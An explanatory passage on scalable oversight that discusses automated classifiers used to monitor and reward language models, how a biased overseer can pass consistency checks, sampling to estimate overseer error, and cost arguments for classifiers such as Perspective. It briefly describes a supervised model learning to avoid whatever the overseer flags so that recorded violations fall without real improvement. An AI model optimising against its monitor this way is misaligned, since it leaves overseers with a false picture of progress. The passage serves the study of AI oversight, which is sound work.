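Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose output is too abundant or too difficult for people to check directly. Usually, other AI systems do much of the checking. A harm classifier that monitors or rewards a language model is a simple example.

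A reviewing model's mistakes are easier to find when the work has a checkable answer. Suppose a weak model reviews programs that a stronger model has written. If it approves a faulty one, the program will eventually fail a test or crash, and the developer can trace the failure to the review. If the same model blocks fair criticism of a minister, or approves an answer about immigration that many people would find hateful, no such failure reveals the mistake. The developer may receive complaints, but people also complain about correct decisions.

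A consistently biased overseer can pass all the usual checks. It gives the same verdict every time, agrees with other models that share its bias, and scores well on labels from annotators who share it too. If its verdicts also serve as a reward, the supervised model learns to avoid whatever the overseer flags, and the resulting drop in recorded violations looks like progress.

A developer can track an automated overseer's overall error rate with a fixed number of human readers, even as the AI system's output grows. If people read a random 1,000 of the system's replies and find that the overseer was wrong about 10% of them, the margin of error is about two percentage points, whether the system wrote a million replies or a billion.

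Rare errors are much harder to find this way. If the overseer makes a serious mistake on one reply in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Developers can look for some of these mistakes by testing the overseer on sentences with known answers, such as quotations, negations and remarks that differ only in the party named, but only if someone has already thought of the problem.

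The results also depend on the outlook of the people who read the sample. On contested subjects, developers should recruit readers with different politics and report the error rate each group finds separately, because an average could hide that one group considers the overseer right 95% of the time and another only 70%. Readers should also record whether they think the overseer misread the text, misapplied the policy or followed a bad policy. Developers can address the first two problems with a better model or clearer instructions, but more training on the same policy would only make the third worse.

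### The case for using classifiers anyway

The strongest argument for harm classifiers is that the realistic alternative is usually no review at all. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Reviewing that many comments by hand would take about 200,000 people, each working seven hours a day and spending ten seconds on each comment. Perspective is also fast enough to warn someone about a comment before they post it, which no human moderator could do on a busy site.

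General language models cost more than Perspective, which is free, but they are still cheap. Becker and colleagues spent $15 using GPT-5-mini to judge a dataset of 16,524 texts, or about a tenth of a cent per text. A person who spent ten seconds reading each text would need about 46 hours.

Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators agreed well only when they had detailed guidelines, and they had just 200 posts to label rather than a moderator's daily quota. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels on about 87% of the texts in the original HateBench dataset. For many posts, the choice of human reviewer probably matters as much as the choice between a person and a good classifier.

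Classifiers are also easier to test and correct than people. Fasching and Lelkes could run the same insults against 125 groups because a classifier doesn't get tired or notice that it is being tested. An operator who finds a bias can change the threshold or the policy and apply the new version to every past decision. Retraining thousands of moderators takes much longer, and they may not all interpret the new rule the same way. This advantage depends on having access to the classifier and a fixed version of it, and Perspective's users didn't fully have either.

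The acceptable error rate depends on how the classifier's verdict is used. In HateDay, about one in five of the highest-scoring tweets was hateful. That is good enough for a moderator deciding what to read first, since a false alarm wastes about ten seconds. If a platform deleted the same tweets automatically, about four in five of the deletions would be wrong.
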